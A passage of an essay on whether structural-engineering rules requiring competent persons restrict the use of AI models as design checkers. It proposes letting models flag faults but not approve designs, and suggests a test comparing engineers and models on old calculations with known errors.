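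Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and the Institution of Structural Engineers asks whether a firm that has AI do the design work meets this requirement. The answer probably depends on how much the engineer decided. A record of the engineer's own assumptions, rejected options and recomputed figures would help to show that a competent person designed the structure and, in the United States, that an engineer was in responsible charge.

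### Whether the rules hold back a useful checker

Caution about AI can also lead to deaths if it keeps engineers from using a checker that works. Models have already exposed errors in physicists' solutions, and five of them caught nearly all the planted errors in radiation doses. A model could compare the forces at every joint in a 1,398-page calculation without fatigue, and that comparison would have exposed the error in Miami. The case for using one is even stronger where no second engineer looks at the design, as nearly happened with the concrete slab under the block wall.

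These rules mostly restrict who may accept a design, and leave engineers free to use a model to look for faults. The Institution of Structural Engineers explicitly lets designers use one to find omissions, and its rule for complex structures restricts which model the checker may use without banning models. This is a better reply to the objection than Cornett's comparison of AI to a chainsaw, which is a hazard without a guard and a tool with one. Cornett concludes that guardrails "are the work, not the obstacle", but the comparison alone doesn't answer the objection, since a guard can also be so clumsy that nobody uses the saw.

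A firm can allow a model to block a design but not to release one. A mistaken objection then takes up some of an engineer's time, but a mistaken approval has no effect as long as people ignore it. Clinicians missed more cases when an AI withheld its uncertain answers, which suggests that people may find this hard. The second engineer should finish checking before seeing the model's comments, so that they don't stop early because it raised no objections.

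Requiring a competent engineer for every design doesn't help where nobody will pay for one. The Institution of Structural Engineers does not specify what result would persuade it to rely on a model as an independent checker. A fair test would give engineers and models the same old calculations, including some with known errors, and count how many wrong designs each accepted.
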